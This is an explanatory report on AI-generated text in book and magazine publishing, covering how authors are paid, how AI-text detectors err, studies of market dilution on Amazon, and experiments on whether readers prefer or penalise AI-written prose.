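# Human authors and AI-generated text in publishing: what is at stake and what detection tools can do

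## How do writers earn a living from publishing, and where does AI text enter?

Writers' income from publishing rests on copyright, the exclusive right to copy and sell a text. Some writers license that right to a publisher for a share of the revenue, and others sell copies themselves. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce a story or a full-length book at almost no cost by typing a request (a prompt) into a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new passages. Much of this text is put on sale or sent to editors without disclosure that AI wrote it. Some publishers and editors now use software that estimates whether a model wrote a given passage. Whether such software can protect people who write for a living depends partly on who pays them and who reads their work before publication, which vary considerably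 between ways of publishing.

### Trade publishing

Trade publishers make books for the general reader and sell them through ordinary bookshops. A writer usually reaches them through a literary agent, who offers the manuscript to editors and keeps a commission, commonly 15% of what the writer earns from it. If an editor wants the book, the writer and publisher sign a contract. The *Writers Legal Guide* (2022), a handbook from the Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation of writers in the United States, describes the contract's main term as a grant of rights "in exchange for a share of the proceeds".

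That share normally begins with an advance, a prepayment of royalties that the publisher makes before the book has sold a copy. Royalties are the percentage the author is due on each sale. The author receives nothing more until the royalties exceed the advance, but usually keeps the advance even if they never do. The Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract* lists the usual rates. Hardcover royalties are 10% of the list price for the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% for the next 5,000 and 15% after that. Trade paperback royalties are 7.5%, and ebook royalties are 25% of net receipts, which is what the publisher receives after the retailer's cut.

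Suppose an author gets a $20,000 advance for a $28 hardcover. The first 5,000 copies earn the author $2.80 each, or $14,000, and later copies earn $3.50, so the book covers its advance at roughly 6,700 copies. Many smaller houses and academic presses apply the same percentages to net receipts on printed books too, which the Authors Guild estimates cuts the author's royalty by 40 to 50%.

An agent and an editor read a manuscript before the publisher pays anything, and the publisher then spends its own money on editing, printing and promotion. Discovering AI text late is therefore expensive, and in 2026 publishers cancelled novels they suspected of containing it. Publishers now write AI clauses into book deals and vet manuscripts with Pangram, a commercial detector, according to Anna Silman's *Wall Street Journal* reporting, which appears in The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

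### Self-publishing and the shared pool

Authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, need no agent or editor and receive no advance. They upload a file, set a price and keep the copyright, and Amazon sells the book and pays them a royalty. Opening an account is free. Amazon can reject or remove a book that breaks its content rules, but its staff don't have to like a book for it to be published.

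Authors of ebooks choose between a 35% and a 70% royalty. According to Amazon's *eBook List Price Requirements*, the higher rate has covered list prices from $2.99 to $12.99 on the American store since July 2026. The ceiling had been $9.99 since 2007. Amazon also deducts a delivery charge that depends on file size. In an example on Amazon's *Earn more with us* page, a $2.99 ebook pays its author $1.79. A self-published author can therefore earn nearly two-thirds as much per copy as the author of the $28 hardcover, on a book at about a tenth of the price. Amazon's *eBook Royalties* lists a royalty of 35 cents a copy for a 99-cent ebook at the lower rate. That is a poor return on a year of writing, but a book that took an afternoon of prompting can make a profit on its first few sales.

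Amazon also has a second payment system, which matters more than these sales for the argument over AI text. Kindle Unlimited, which Amazon renamed Kindle+ in October 2026, is a subscription library. Readers in the United States pay $11.99 a month to borrow up to 20 titles at a time, and the price and rules did not change with the name (McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*). Trade publishers supply some of the books. Self-publishing authors can add an ebook by enrolling it in KDP Select, but they may not sell it anywhere else while it is enrolled.

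A borrowed book earns no royalty on a sale. As Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* explains, the company decides each month how much money to put into a common fund and divides it by pages read. Amazon standardises page lengths, so that large type gains an author nothing, and counts a page only the first time a given subscriber reads or listens to it. Leaving aside adjustments between countries, and France, where authors set a price per page, the sum is simple:

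author's payment = monthly fund × (pages read in the author's books ÷ pages read in all enrolled books)

The total for June 2026 was $67.0 million, according to Amazon's *Why Enroll in KDP Select?*. An author whose books accounted for one in every million pages read would have received about $67. In 2025 the rate was typically a little over $0.0045 per page, according to *Kindle Unlimited* by ScribeCount, which sells tools to authors. At that rate, a 300-page novel earns about $1.40 when a subscriber finishes it and perhaps 20 cents when the subscriber gives up at page 45.

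Kindle+ pays writers from a shared fund, so every page that subscribers read in one book lowers the share that goes to all the others, whereas a bookshop sale costs another writer money only if the reader would otherwise have bought that writer's book. An AI-generated novel therefore takes money from the fund only if subscribers read it, although an unread one may still crowd other books out of search results. Amazon reviews the size of the fund monthly and can enlarge it, so more reading need not mean a lower rate per page. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that monthly ebook releases in Amazon's store roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025.

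### Magazines and scholarly journals

Fiction magazines mostly pay a flat fee by the word. Uncanny Magazine, which publishes fantasy and science fiction, offers 10 cents, so a 5,000-word story earns $500 however many people read it. Asimov's Science Fiction offers 8 to 10 cents for short stories and, in its *Writer's Guidelines*, invites work from any writer, previously published or not. Many fiction writers make their first sale through such open submissions, which also require editors to look at whatever arrives.

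In February 2023, Neil Clarke, editor of the science fiction and fantasy magazine *Clarkesworld*, disclosed that 38% of that month's submissions had been spam that led to bans, in a wave of stories clearly written with AI (reported in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, 2023). The magazine, which has published 241 issues since October 2006 (Liptak, 2026), was paying 12 cents a word at the time. Clarke had heard from other editors that well-known magazines with permanently open submissions suffered more than those with short reading windows or lower rates, and he connected the problem with websites that promote schemes for making money by writing. The senders lost almost nothing when a story was rejected, but their submissions took up editors' reading time, to the detriment of unknown writers further down the queue. Small magazines also have few places to offer. Extra Teeth (2026),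 a Scottish literary magazine that refuses AI-written work, has sixteen per issue.

Scholarly journals don't pay their authors. An editor sends each submitted article to other researchers for peer review, which they usually do unpaid, and the publisher earns its money from library subscriptions or from a fee that the author's university or funder pays on acceptance. Authors benefit indirectly, because appointments, promotions and grants depend heavily on publication. AI text in a journal therefore takes no royalties from anyone, but it uses up reviewers' time and weakens the evidence universities use to decide whom to hire. Reviewers can use language models too, so AI text may also enter through peer review.

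### From looking something up to generating a chapter

Writers use AI in very different ways. A historical novelist may ask a model what a tram ticket cost in Lisbon in 1930, check the answer and write the scene unaided. Another writer, stuck on a plot, may ask for ten reasons why a lighthouse keeper would abandon the post, and use one. A chemist whose first language is Korean may have a model correct the articles and verb endings in a finished paper. Another writer may paste in a flat paragraph, ask for a livelier version and keep the result. Someone else may give the model a two-line synopsis, tell it to "write chapter four" and copy the output into the manuscript.

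The last of these clearly produces AI-generated text, meaning text whose wording came from a language model, whoever asked for it. The chemist's paper is AI-assisted, because a person wrote it and then had a model edit it. The novelist's tram and the lighthouse keeper left no model wording on the page. The livelier paragraph is harder to classify, because the thought is the writer's but most of the words may not be. Cases in the middle of this range are also common. Nearly half of authors now use AI to assist with their work, according to survey evidence in the NBER summary.

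Publishing venues have different rules on AI use. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require KDP authors to declare AI-generated text to Amazon but exempt AI-assisted text, which includes text brainstormed with AI. *Strange Horizons*, another science fiction magazine, accepts the use of basic spelling and grammar checkers but refuses a story if generative AI "was used at any point in the story's development". The lighthouse story, whose author wrote every sentence, would therefore need no declaration at Amazon but would be refused by *Strange Horizons*.

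Amazon's rule classes text that a model drafted as AI-generated, even after substantial human editing, but text that a person drafted and a model polished as only AI-assisted. Two paragraphs with these opposite histories could end up almost word for word the same, so the finished wording may not show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. Moving the line between the two categories would not remove this difficulty.

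Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, had a similar problem when testing the detector Pangram. It labelled a short answer straight from ChatGPT "100% AI generated", with low confidence. After Adami edited the answer by hand, Pangram labelled it "100% moderately AI assisted", though it was still AI-generated under Amazon's definition. This was one short text, and detectors tend to do better on longer ones, but the mismatch arises partly from differing definitions, which a more accurate detector would not resolve. The question "was this written by AI?" often has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which use of AI is meant, how much of the text it affected, and whose rule applies.

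### How a detector can be wrong

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a passage, using only the wording and not the writer's notes or drafts. It flags a passage or manuscript that it classifies as containing AI text. Some detectors also report a percentage, which is easy to misread. A result of 40% from Pangram is an estimate that 40% of the text is AI-generated or AI-assisted, whereas other tools give the probability that the text as a whole is.

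A false positive is human writing that a detector flags, and a miss is AI text that it passes as human. Both errors depend on a threshold that someone has to choose, the score above which the detector flags a text.

Suppose an editor tests a detector on 100 stories by people and 100 by a language model, and the detector scores each story from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 50, it flags 95 of the model's stories and 4 of the human ones, so the miss rate is 5% and the false positive rate is 4%. If the editor raises the threshold to 90, the detector flags only one human story and 80 of the model's. The false positive rate falls to 1%, but the miss rate rises to 20%. An editor clearing spam from a magazine's inbox and a publisher about to cancel a contract have good reason to set the threshold differently.

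### Responses, and what they are meant to protect

Detecting AI text is one response among several. Another is to certify human text, so that honest writers can identify their work without anyone having to accuse others. The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark does this, as does ProudlyHuman, an Australian scheme that the Reuters Institute describes. Detection and certification overlap more than their advocates suggest, since ProudlyHuman runs submitted text through a combination of detectors before it awards a certificate. A third response is to change the law, chiefly copyright law, so that AI companies must pay for the books they train their models on, or to require sellers to label AI text.

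People who press for these measures usually have one of two things in mind. One is the cultural standing of writing, which includes the regard that readers, critics and prize juries give a book because a person wrote it, and the trust that this person is the one named on the cover. Vauhini Vara sees "a crisis of trust" in publishing, in an *Atlantic* piece quoted by The Week. A writer who falls under suspicion, for instance, can lose standing without losing a sale.

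Rogelberg (2026), in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, reports the fear that AI books are cutting into human authors' pay. Most authors already earned little from their books. The Authors Guild (2023) surveyed 5,699 published authors in the United States and found a median book income in 2022 of $2,000, or $10,000 among those who wrote full time. Including income from editing, teaching, journalism and similar work, the full-time median was $20,000. Full-time romance writers had a median book income of $31,725, compared with $5,000 for full-time literary novelists. Full-time authors who published their own books, the group most exposed to Amazon's pool, had a median of $12,800.

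Median earnings of full-time writers in the UK also fell, by 11% in real terms between 2019 and 2021, according to Creative PEC's *Authors' Earnings in the UK*. That fall came before ChatGPT existed, so a drop in authors' incomes since 2022 would not by itself show that AI text was the cause.

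## Is AI text reducing what human authors earn?

Writers' incomes had been falling for years before ChatGPT. Median earnings from writing in the UK dropped from £10,497 in 2018 to £7,000 in the 2022 survey, according to The Bookseller's *Write on*. The Authors Guild estimates that full-time authors' earnings in the United States have fallen roughly 42% since 2009, and links this to readers borrowing books instead of buying them. To separate any effect of AI text from that longer decline, it helps to work out how a large influx of cheap books should affect other authors' earnings, then look for that effect in sales records.

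### How more books can mean less money for each

Generating a novel now costs almost nothing, so people are selling books that once wouldn't have been worth the effort, and the number of titles is growing. Readers' free time and budgets don't grow with it. If their spending grows more slowly than the number of titles, the average title earns less. Market dilution is this fall in each work's sales and visibility when many cheap substitutes enter a market. Lawyers now also use the term in copyright cases over AI training.

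However, average earnings per book can fall even when human authors lose nothing. Suppose 100 human-written novels earn $1,000 each in a year, $100,000 in total, and then 100 AI-generated novels appear and earn $100 each. If readers buy the AI novels with extra money, total earnings rise to $110,000 and the average falls to $550, but the human authors still earn $1,000 each. If readers buy them instead of the human-written novels, the total stays at $100,000, the average falls to $500, and the human authors earn $900 each. The averages are nearly the same, so a study of dilution has to track the earnings of human-written books as well as the market as a whole.

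An AI-generated thriller that climbs into its genre's top ranks takes sales directly and pushes another book down, out of sight of readers who browse from the top. It also draws money from the shared Kindle Unlimited (now Kindle+) fund whenever subscribers read it.

### Three times as many books

Amazon's monthly ebook releases tripled, according to *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the latest revision of a paper first issued in January. Books containing AI text made up more than half of all 2025 releases, and readers use them less than other books.

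The May 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, explains how Reimers and Waldfogel counted the new English-language ebooks in Amazon's search results each month in each of the store's 30 categories. The total was about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 by late 2025. Growth varied widely between categories. The busiest month of 2025 brought 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and about three times as many romances, but only 1.3 times as many titles in Amazon's literature and fiction category.

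To estimate how many of these books contained AI text, the economists ran roughly the first 1,000 words of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through the detector Pangram. It flagged almost nothing from before 2023, but the flagged share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. Because the economists tested only the openings, they would have missed books with AI text only in later chapters. They also made an estimate that didn't rely on a detector. If people kept writing books at the 2022 rate and AI accounted for all the growth, a tripling of releases would mean that two-thirds of new books contained AI text, which is close to the share Pangram flagged.

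Most of the additional books found few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings as a proxy for sales, after checking on a separate large sample that the two are closely correlated. Human-written books had 81.9 ratings on average, compared with 5.9 for books with AI text. Much of that gap is because the human-written books include older ones that have had longer to collect ratings, and because AI text is more common in some categories than others. After adjusting for both, they still found that books with AI text had 61% fewer ratings.

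Most of the difference comes from which writers used AI. Authors whose earlier books had done poorly were more likely to use it, and more than 40% of newcomers' books contained AI text, against about 10% of books by authors who had published before 2023. When the economists compared books by the same author with and without AI, the gap was only 35 to 40% as large, and it narrowed between 2023 and 2025. The narrowing matters for human authors because better AI books compete harder for their readers.

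### What the sales records show

Ratings are only indirect evidence of earnings. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using private sales records from one of the five largest trade publishers. The records give daily sales, prices and ranks on Amazon for about 500,000 ebooks, which account for roughly 95% of the copies sold there each day.

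The researchers started from all the self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026 and discarded titles that had hardly sold, those whose sales rank never got better than 1.5 million. From the rest they drew a random sample of 15,000, roughly in proportion to the size of each genre, and 14,419 of these had usable sales data. None disclosed whether it contained AI text. The researchers obtained the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon and ran them through Pangram chapter by chapter. The detector splits a text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score was the percentage of its windows with any label other than human-written, so AI-assisted passages counted as well as AI-generated ones.

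The researchers then compared three groups of books over each book's launch window, which runs from any pre-orders to 90 days after release.

| Share of the book's text flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, books with more than a quarter of their text flagged earned about half as much per title as books with none flagged. The pattern changes little if the cutoff is moved to 10% or 50%. Books with more than 10% of their text flagged made up 24.9% of titles and earned 15.2% of revenue, while those with more than 50% flagged made up 15.0% of titles and earned 7.1%.

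The one-fifth share of titles is much lower than the half or more that Reimers and Waldfogel report, but the two papers cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included every category, and AI text is most common in nonfiction such as travel and computing. They also kept the many titles that hardly anyone buys, which Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded.

Books with a lot of AI text accounted for almost none of the copies sold in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also ranked the sampled books in each genre every week, and by mid-2026 books with at least some flagged text held about 40% of the top 25 places. They were less common among the strongest launches. Of the 5% of books with the best launch sales, 73% had no flagged text and 10% had more than a quarter of their text flagged.

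### How much of the fall is dilution?

According to the paper's abstract, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. Much of this apparent dilution could have happened without any AI, because the sample contains no book released before January 2023 and so starts almost empty.

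In a hypothetical market with no AI, authors release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later quarter. A dataset that counts only books released from the first quarter on would show 1,000 selling books in that quarter and 13,000 in the thirteenth, while quarterly revenue would rise from $1 million to $2.2 million. Revenue per selling book would fall from $1,000 to about $170, even though every novel did equally well. The real figures must include some of this accumulation, but the growth multiples alone can't show how much. They also don't measure total reader spending on books, because the sample leaves out older titles and nearly all trade-published ones.

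The launch-window comparison avoids the problem by giving a novel from 2023 and a novel from 2025 the same time in which to sell, regardless of how many older books are in the record. In the imaginary market, it would correctly find no change. In the real market, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no flagged text. The paper's argument rests mostly on this second result, because adding poorly selling AI books to a market automatically lowers the overall average but not the average of a group that excludes them.

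In science fiction, the average for all books rose 4% while the average for books with no flagged text fell, so the gain went to books with AI text.

The exclusion depends on the detector's accuracy. If more AI text slipped past Pangram in 2025 than in 2023, low-earning AI books would have lowered the average of the supposedly human group. This probably can't explain a large fall. If the hidden books earned half as much as human ones, as the flagged books did, they would have to make up a fifth of the group to lower its average by 10%. Pangram measured a miss rate of 0.14% in its own tests, and although it will miss more text that authors have reworked to escape detection, a fifth of the group is a large share. False positives matter less to this comparison than to an individual author. One wrongly flagged window is enough to move a human-written novel into the middle group, but that shrinks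 the human group without obviously lowering its average earnings.

Average sales in the human group could also have changed because of who left it. If the most successful writers had switched to AI, the average for the remaining books would have fallen even if each book sold as well as before. Reimers and Waldfogel found instead that less successful authors were more likely to switch, which should have raised the average.

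A market-wide slump is harder to rule out. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that revenue per book rose by 35% among books with no flagged text in one genre, the cluster of fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI text reached latest and least. They argue that such a slump would have hit fantasy too. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on one genre out of eight, and fantasy may have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI. The timing also doesn't neatly match the spread of AI text, because revenue per book rose for all three groups in 2024, when AI text was already common in new books, and fell only in 2025.

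Other comparisons in the paper give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Books with no flagged text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the months and genres with the least AI text, and about 63% in those with the most. This is partly arithmetic, because a group that supplies a smaller share of the books will tend to hold fewer of the places. Human-written books' lead in revenue was also 8.4 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. We would expect this where books compete for a shared fund, but the researchers don't treat it as a causal effect of the subscription, and they had only eight genres to sort into groups.

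"Revenue" here means copies multiplied by the price to the customer, before Amazon takes its share. The sales records don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, for which Amazon pays by the page. The figures therefore track demand for a book but only approximate what its author received.

The researchers describe their results as associations. I think the evidence, mainly the launch-window result, makes it likely that AI text has reduced what a typical self-published novel earns. How much of the fall it caused is unknown, and the 19.2-fold and 8.9-fold figures are a poor guide to that.

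### Steady output, smaller income

Reimers and Waldfogel reach a more positive conclusion about authors. In the May version of their paper, they write that AI "has not displaced authors active prior to LLMs". In the latest version, they report that authors who were publishing before 2023 have increased their releases, while these authors' output without AI has held steady.

Authors' income can fall while their output stays steady. For example, a novelist who publishes two books a year would earn $2,000 less in 2025 than in 2023 if launch earnings fell from $5,000 to $4,000 per book. Authors may even publish more because each book earns less. Many also write for reasons other than money, so their output is a slow and unreliable sign of financial trouble.

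AI does affect how much people produce in some creative markets. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a website where illustrators post their work. Illustrators who drew characters that had become common in AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads by more than other illustrators did.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books were attracting about as many ratings as before, which is hard to reconcile with falling revenue per book. Falling prices could explain it, since a cheaper book can have as many readers and earn less. The choice of books could also explain it. Reimers and Waldfogel's sample covers every category and includes trade publishers' titles, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at the self-published fiction where competition from AI is probably fiercest. Reimers and Waldfogel also projected each book's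 ratings to six years after release, which requires a lot of estimation for a 2025 title. Applying both measures to the same books would show which explanation is right.

### What writers report

Surveys include the trade-published authors whom the sales study leaves out, and they cover the other work that many writers rely on for income. But they depend on writers' own judgement of why their income changed, and they often mix past losses with losses that writers expect.

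The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey, conducted between February and May 2025, of 258 published novelists, 90% of them with traditional publishers. Of these, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, 85% expected it to do so in future, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Some of the losses came from work other than books. Clementine Collett, who wrote the report, says the freelance copywriting and translation that support many novelists are "rapidly drying up".

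Evidence from copywriters is consistent with that but doesn't measure a loss. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), with 573 respondents in the UK, gives median earnings of £33,000 for freelancers and £48,000 for in-house employees. Only 5% of employed copywriters were considering going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier years. Clients, colleagues or employers required 35% of respondents to use AI, nearly double the previous year's share. But ProCopywriters also says that some problems in the freelance market, such as late payment, predate AI, and a gap between two groups in one year doesn't show that either group's income fell.

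Translators report the clearest damage. In a January 2024 Society of Authors survey, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). Among fiction writers, 65% expected AI to reduce their future income.

*Brave New World?*, a more recent report from the UK's creative industries, gives much higher figures. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, 86% of the authors surveyed said AI had already reduced their earnings, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. The surveys asked different people, and writers whom AI has hurt have more reason to answer a survey about it, so the difference between Cambridge's 39% and this 86% doesn't show a trend. The report's figures for cancelled commissions, 36% of translators and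 26% of illustrators, match those in the January 2024 survey and probably come from it, so they shouldn't count as new evidence.

Self-published authors give a more mixed account. Written Word Media's *2026 Mid-Year Author Survey* (2026), from a company that sells book promotion, found that 23% of 582 authors had a growing business, 22% a steady one and 30% a declining one. Among those making $2,500 to $10,000 a month, 36% reported decline and 41% growth. Respondents complained of AI books crowding the store, but those in the middle of the income range put much of the blame on a change to Amazon's ranking algorithm. One said that sales had "nosedived in April," halving their earnings. Lower royalties on audiobooks hurt others. The respondents volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for self-published authors in general, but the responses suggest that AI is not behind every recent loss.

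Repeating the big surveys of author income with the same questions would measure any change directly. Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023) reports that in the American survey for 2022, median book income was up 9% from 2018 after inflation, entirely because of full-time authors. That survey is a useful baseline because it covers the last year before AI text spread. The Authors Guild (2026) writes in its account of 2025 that the predicted risks to the profession "started to materialize", but the Guild campaigns on the issue, and its statement is no substitute for a new survey.

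### Who gains

Readers have gained something from books with AI text. Economists measure such gains as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. In the May version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that if all books with AI text disappeared, readers would lose 0.4% of their surplus for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another.

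Reimers and Waldfogel first put the eventual gain at a quarter to a half, but NBER's summary of an intermediate version gave 5 to 10%, and the latest abstract describes the gain only as modest. The first two estimates compared the whole supply of books before and after language models arrived. The May version used the detector to separate out the books with AI text, which is closer to the question. The gain comes from the middle of the market. The increase in releases did not improve the quality of the 200 most-read new books in each category each month, but below that level the book at any given rank was better than the one that held that rank before.

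The Conversable Economist, an economics blog, describes this as a real but modest benefit if readers can easily ignore the bad books. Books with AI text also cost less, averaging $7.93 against $16.53 for books without it. The surplus figure leaves out what authors earn, so a reader's saving on a cheaper novel counts as a gain even when another novelist has lost the sale.

Some writers have done very well with AI. "Coral Hart", a South African romance novelist, has used it to produce 370 novels under 21 pen names since early 2025 and reports earning "high six figures", according to a Guardian account quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). If that means about $800,000, each novel brought in a little over $2,000. Hart had published for years before that and now combines several chatbots, with ChatGPT for dialogue and Grok for sex scenes,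 according to Wilkins's *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (2026). Hart believes Amazon's algorithm rewards authors who release a book at least monthly. Mass production is older than AI, though, and Hart knows of authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep pace.

Volume doesn't guarantee sales. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that Bill Johns has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon and aims for ten more a week, the most Amazon allows, yet some have never sold a copy. In the sales study, more than half of the 824 authors who released a book with substantial AI text didn't release another in the following year. Of the 385 who did, 287 increased their output. The highest earner had only eight such titles, which brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut. The best-selling book sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

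Writers who write their own books can benefit from AI too. Stan, in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, argues that AI offers aspiring novelists editorial advice they have long struggled to get. In the Written Word Media survey, 38% of authors with growing businesses sold translations of their books, compared with 23% of the rest. AI has made translation far cheaper, which gives a novelist with twenty titles to sell abroad a new source of income. The translators who would otherwise have done this work are among those who report losing commissions.

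## Do readers care who wrote a book, and what could literary culture lose?

Amazon's sales records show that readers will buy novels containing undisclosed AI text, but not whether those readers would mind if they knew. Experimenters can test which passages readers prefer by hiding who wrote them, and test whether readers care who wrote a passage by showing everyone the same one under different authors' names.

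### Blind tests

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage to recreate, and earned $75 per attempt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models, were given the same instructions.

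Three people imitated each author, producing 150 human passages, and the researchers paired each with an AI passage on the same subject. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged the pairs without knowing which passage was AI-generated, and no writer judged their own work. For some pairs, the judges picked the better-written passage. For others, they also saw the real author's passage and picked the imitation closer to it in style.

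In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. For each author, they then trained a separate version of the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages used in the contest. Each version wrote one new passage, which competed against the three human imitations of that author.

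The paper gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a passage that readers choose 75% of the time has odds of 75 ÷ 25, or 3. The odds ratio here divides the AI passage's odds of being the reader's choice by the human passage's odds. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, then

odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]²

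A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human writer. Squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. If readers pick the AI passage 75% of the time, three times as often as the human one, the ratio is 9. In the table below, the percentages for prompted AI come from applying this formula to the paper's odds ratios, and those for fine-tuned AI are the researchers' own estimates.

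| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, trained writers clearly preferred human-written passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI passages on quality. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages, and detectors classified most of them as human-written.

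This doesn't show that a model can outwrite Han Kang. The AI competed with early-career writers imitating someone else's voice, because readers might have recognised the original authors' own passages. The fine-tuned models had also trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers' instructions included 20 extracts. Passages of a few hundred words can't show whether a model can hold a plot together, and the contest used only 30 fine-tuned passages, each three times. But newer models are stronger than GPT-4o, so the gap between prompted AI and trained writers may since have narrowed.

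*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is not a second test of the result, though its figures look more dramatic. Expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs against prompted AI, and the AI passage in 62% of pairs after the AI was fine-tuned. The writers, the task and the level of agreement among the expert judges all match the earlier paper. The percentages differ because the later paper counts the majority verdict of three judges on each pair. If each judge prefers the human passage 73% of the time, a majority of three will prefer it about 82% of the time.

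The newer paper is more useful on readers' reasons. General readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One, judging imitations of David Foster Wallace, an American novelist known for very long sentences, called the sentences "unbearably long". The trained writers gave longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view and what an image contributed to the passage.

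Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers. They first sent each writer pairs of texts in which a judge had preferred AI writing to the writer's own, or the writer had preferred it to a colleague's. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". Several came to value writing for the author's intention and process, since polished prose no longer set people apart.

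Ease of reading may explain much of the general readers' preference. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, yet tended to assume the more readable text was human. Experts and other readers were also split before this contest. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists four earlier comparisons of AI and human writing. AI did better in the two that used average readers, and people did better in the two that used literary experts.

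A much larger group, more than 86,000 readers, took a New York Times quiz in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the quiz was a looser test. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) objects that the newspaper let Claude choose the human passages before writing its own versions of them, and that some of the choices were not especially good.

### The same words under another name

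*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers used samples written by ChatGPT and kept the text the same while varying what readers believed about its author. Readers who believed AI had written a piece rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to the business school's own account, Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human qualities and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. Readers penalized the work mainly because it felt less authentic, and they also penalized writing that a person had produced with AI help.

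Readers often prefer AI text when they don't know who wrote it, but mark it down when they think an AI did. Haverals and Martin (2025) measured both effects on the same material in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people which of the two versions better matched the named style, such as a sonnet or an account in Cockney.

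| What the labels told readers | Share choosing the AI version |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3% |
| The truth | 47.8% |
| The reverse of the truth | 61.5% |

The average of the two labelled groups is 54.7%, almost the same as the unlabelled figure, so the wording and the label seem to act separately. Readers leaned about five points towards GPT-4's wording, and labels moved them about seven points towards whichever version they believed a person had written. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Researchers therefore need a blind test to learn which text readers prefer without a label, and a labelling experiment to learn what they will choose once they see who wrote a book.

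Participants in the experiment judged style, not enjoyment, and the human label included Queneau's name, which may have added some prestige. When 13 language models were given the same task, the labels shifted their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people, so a model used to rank submissions could be biased by information about who wrote them.

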